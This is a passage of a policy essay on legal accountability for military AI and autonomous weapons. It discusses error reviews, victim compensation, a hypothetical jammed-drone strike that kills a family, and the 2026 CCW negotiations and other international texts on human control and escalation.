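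In Erskine's report, Deeks recommends that governments commit to transparent reviews of AI errors and suggests existing reviews of civilian casualties as a model. An investigation of an AI-assisted strike would have to cover more, including the software's version, training data and recent updates. It would therefore cost more and need the supplier's cooperation, which the government should secure in the contract. Deeks also wants contracts that give the military a clear understanding of a system's data, training and limitations.

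Publishing evidence is a separate step from keeping it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a state could keep all the evidence needed to establish its legal responsibility and still disclose none of it at home. It proposes notifying legislatures through the committees that already handle secret material. That would protect sensitive sources, but if the committee could never speak publicly, the relatives of the dead would learn nothing.

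Discipline should extend to the people who made the error likely, such as an official who waived a test or a general who doubled the pace without adding staff. In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (2024), the law professor Leah West argues that existing law on commanders and states is enough to maintain accountability, and that armies should concentrate on predictable systems, training and discipline. This is good advice for preventing harm, but her view of what happens afterwards is too optimistic, because command responsibility requires a subordinate's crime, and a machine's mistake may not involve one. An army can still remove a careless officer from command without proving a crime, but there is a danger that it will do so only to the most junior person involved.

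Victims can receive compensation even if no one is found guilty. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would be responsible for the harm their autonomous weapons cause even if no individual had criminal intent. Filler gives a moral reason to compensate victims of lawful strikes too. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, he argues that even a justified decision to harm people leaves a "moral remainder", for which the decision-maker is still responsible. A payment and an apology are one way to acknowledge that responsibility.

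Money is not a serious obstacle. In 2019 Congress authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on voluntary payments for civilian harm, roughly the price of one or two cruise missiles, and in some years the Pentagon has spent almost none of it. A compensation scheme can go years without helping anyone if families have no office to apply to and the army doesn't accept their evidence.

### A jammed drone

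Suppose an army sends a drone towards enemy fuel trucks parked near a town. A pilot steers it by video until the enemy jams the signal. The drone's software then takes over, searches for a truck and hits a van, killing a family of four.

An escalation assessment and a legal review would have required the army to decide, before buying the drone, what it should do without a signal. Khachatryan recommends that systems switch to a cautious mode, such as surveillance only, when conditions are uncertain. Under that rule, the drone would have stopped looking for a target, and the family would have lived. But an enemy could then stop any such drone by jamming it, which is the main reason armies want drones that can finish an attack alone. The army might instead let the drone continue only if the pilot had already approved a particular truck and the software had tracked it continuously since then.

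If the army allowed the drone to choose its own target, a named officer would have accepted the risk for this area and this hour. The army could not blame the jamming, since it bought the drone because it expected jamming. Logs sent before the signal failed would show what the pilot saw. The state would pay the surviving relatives, and investigators would publish how often the software had confused vans with trucks.

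Several problems would remain. The best evidence might be in the wreckage, which the enemy would hold and might misrepresent. There is no agreed limit on how often such a drone may hit the wrong vehicle. If everyone had taken proper care, the family would receive money and an explanation, but perhaps nobody would deserve blame. Even a full investigation of this strike would not show whether drones that resist jamming had led the army to attack more often. That would require comparing the whole campaign with the forecast in the escalation assessment.

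### What governments have agreed

In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, adopted eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This principle does not identify which person is responsible, so an army could comply with it by blaming a general, a junior operator or a programmer.

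The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States drafted in 2023, is more specific. According to West, 54 states had endorsed it by September 2024. Russia and China were not among them. The endorsing states agree that people should use "appropriate care" when they develop, deploy and use military AI, that defence personnel should be able to audit the systems, and that users should have enough training to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias.

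"Appropriate care" is not an established legal standard. West takes it to mean a conscious decision based on knowledge of the system, the target, the surroundings and the law, which is a sensible reading. Much of the declaration would help the officer who has to check a proposed target, but it is not binding, and it gives the right to audit only to a state's own defence staff.

The United States and China have also made statements about human control, but it is unclear what they agreed. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks contained this. China's account, according to *The AI arms race has a new front*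 (Thorbecke, 2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Requiring only that humans be involved is a weak standard, because an officer who approves a target in twenty seconds meets it.

### The argument over one verb in Geneva

The CCW's members came closest to a treaty at their review conference in November 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

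In Løvold's account, the majority gave up one phrase after another during the final night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the text still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of these words, and its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, the text provided only that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

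Supporters of a treaty argue that governments did not write the existing laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led these supporters at the conference, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. In a working paper written before the conference, the ICRC (2026) recommended that a treaty ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which are military however they are being used. A fuel truck or a petrol station becomes a military objective only through its use, so this rule would have barred the jammed drone from targeting either.

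The United States prefers voluntary norms. It also prefers "human judgment" to "human control" because, as West explains, a person can have complete control of a weapon and still use it badly, whereas judgment includes deciding whether, where and why to use it. The distinction is fair, and an officer in the Minab case could have had full control over the missiles. But the American standard is "appropriate" judgment, which varies with circumstances, and each government would assess its own judgment.

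Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against defence needs. The first claim is partly right, because the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions apply to every weapon. But those duties may not be clear enough for a weapon that picks its target after launch, and lawyers still disagree about when such an attack begins.

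The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, like his government, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. Schwarz told Løvold that it was a "damp squib outcome" that cast doubt on the whole negotiating framework. Her judgement seems more accurate, since Russia and the United States can each still block a binding text in 2028. Løvold concludes that states wanting rules will have to seek them elsewhere. They could adopt rules without requiring consensus, as governments did for landmines, but the countries with the most advanced systems would probably stay out.

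The mandate also leaves out the AI that armies use most. Regan notes that the CCW has covered only autonomous weapons, while the General Assembly asked states in a 2024 resolution for their views on other military uses of AI. Even a strong protocol might not apply to Maven or Lavender, because a person approves each strike.

### Whether any of these texts covers escalation

| Text | On lawful use and accountability | On escalation |
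|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | Humanitarian law applies, and accountability stays with people | Nothing direct, though states should consider proliferation and terrorists' access |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Care, auditing and training within a human chain of command | An early version called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final one omitted it |
| CCW mandate, November 2026 | An instrument on autonomous weapons, with its legal force undecided | No agreed provision |
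| US and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | Human involvement or control | Possibly relevant, but there is no published joint text |

The CCW is poorly suited to setting rules on escalation, because it regulates how armed forces use conventional weapons once they are fighting. Two other texts address escalation more directly. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers the worst form of escalation but not the conventional strikes that might lead to it. The General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons warned of an arms race and a lower threshold for using force, but it is not binding. Neither text requires a government to assess these dangers before it buys a system, or to refuse the system if the assessment is bad.
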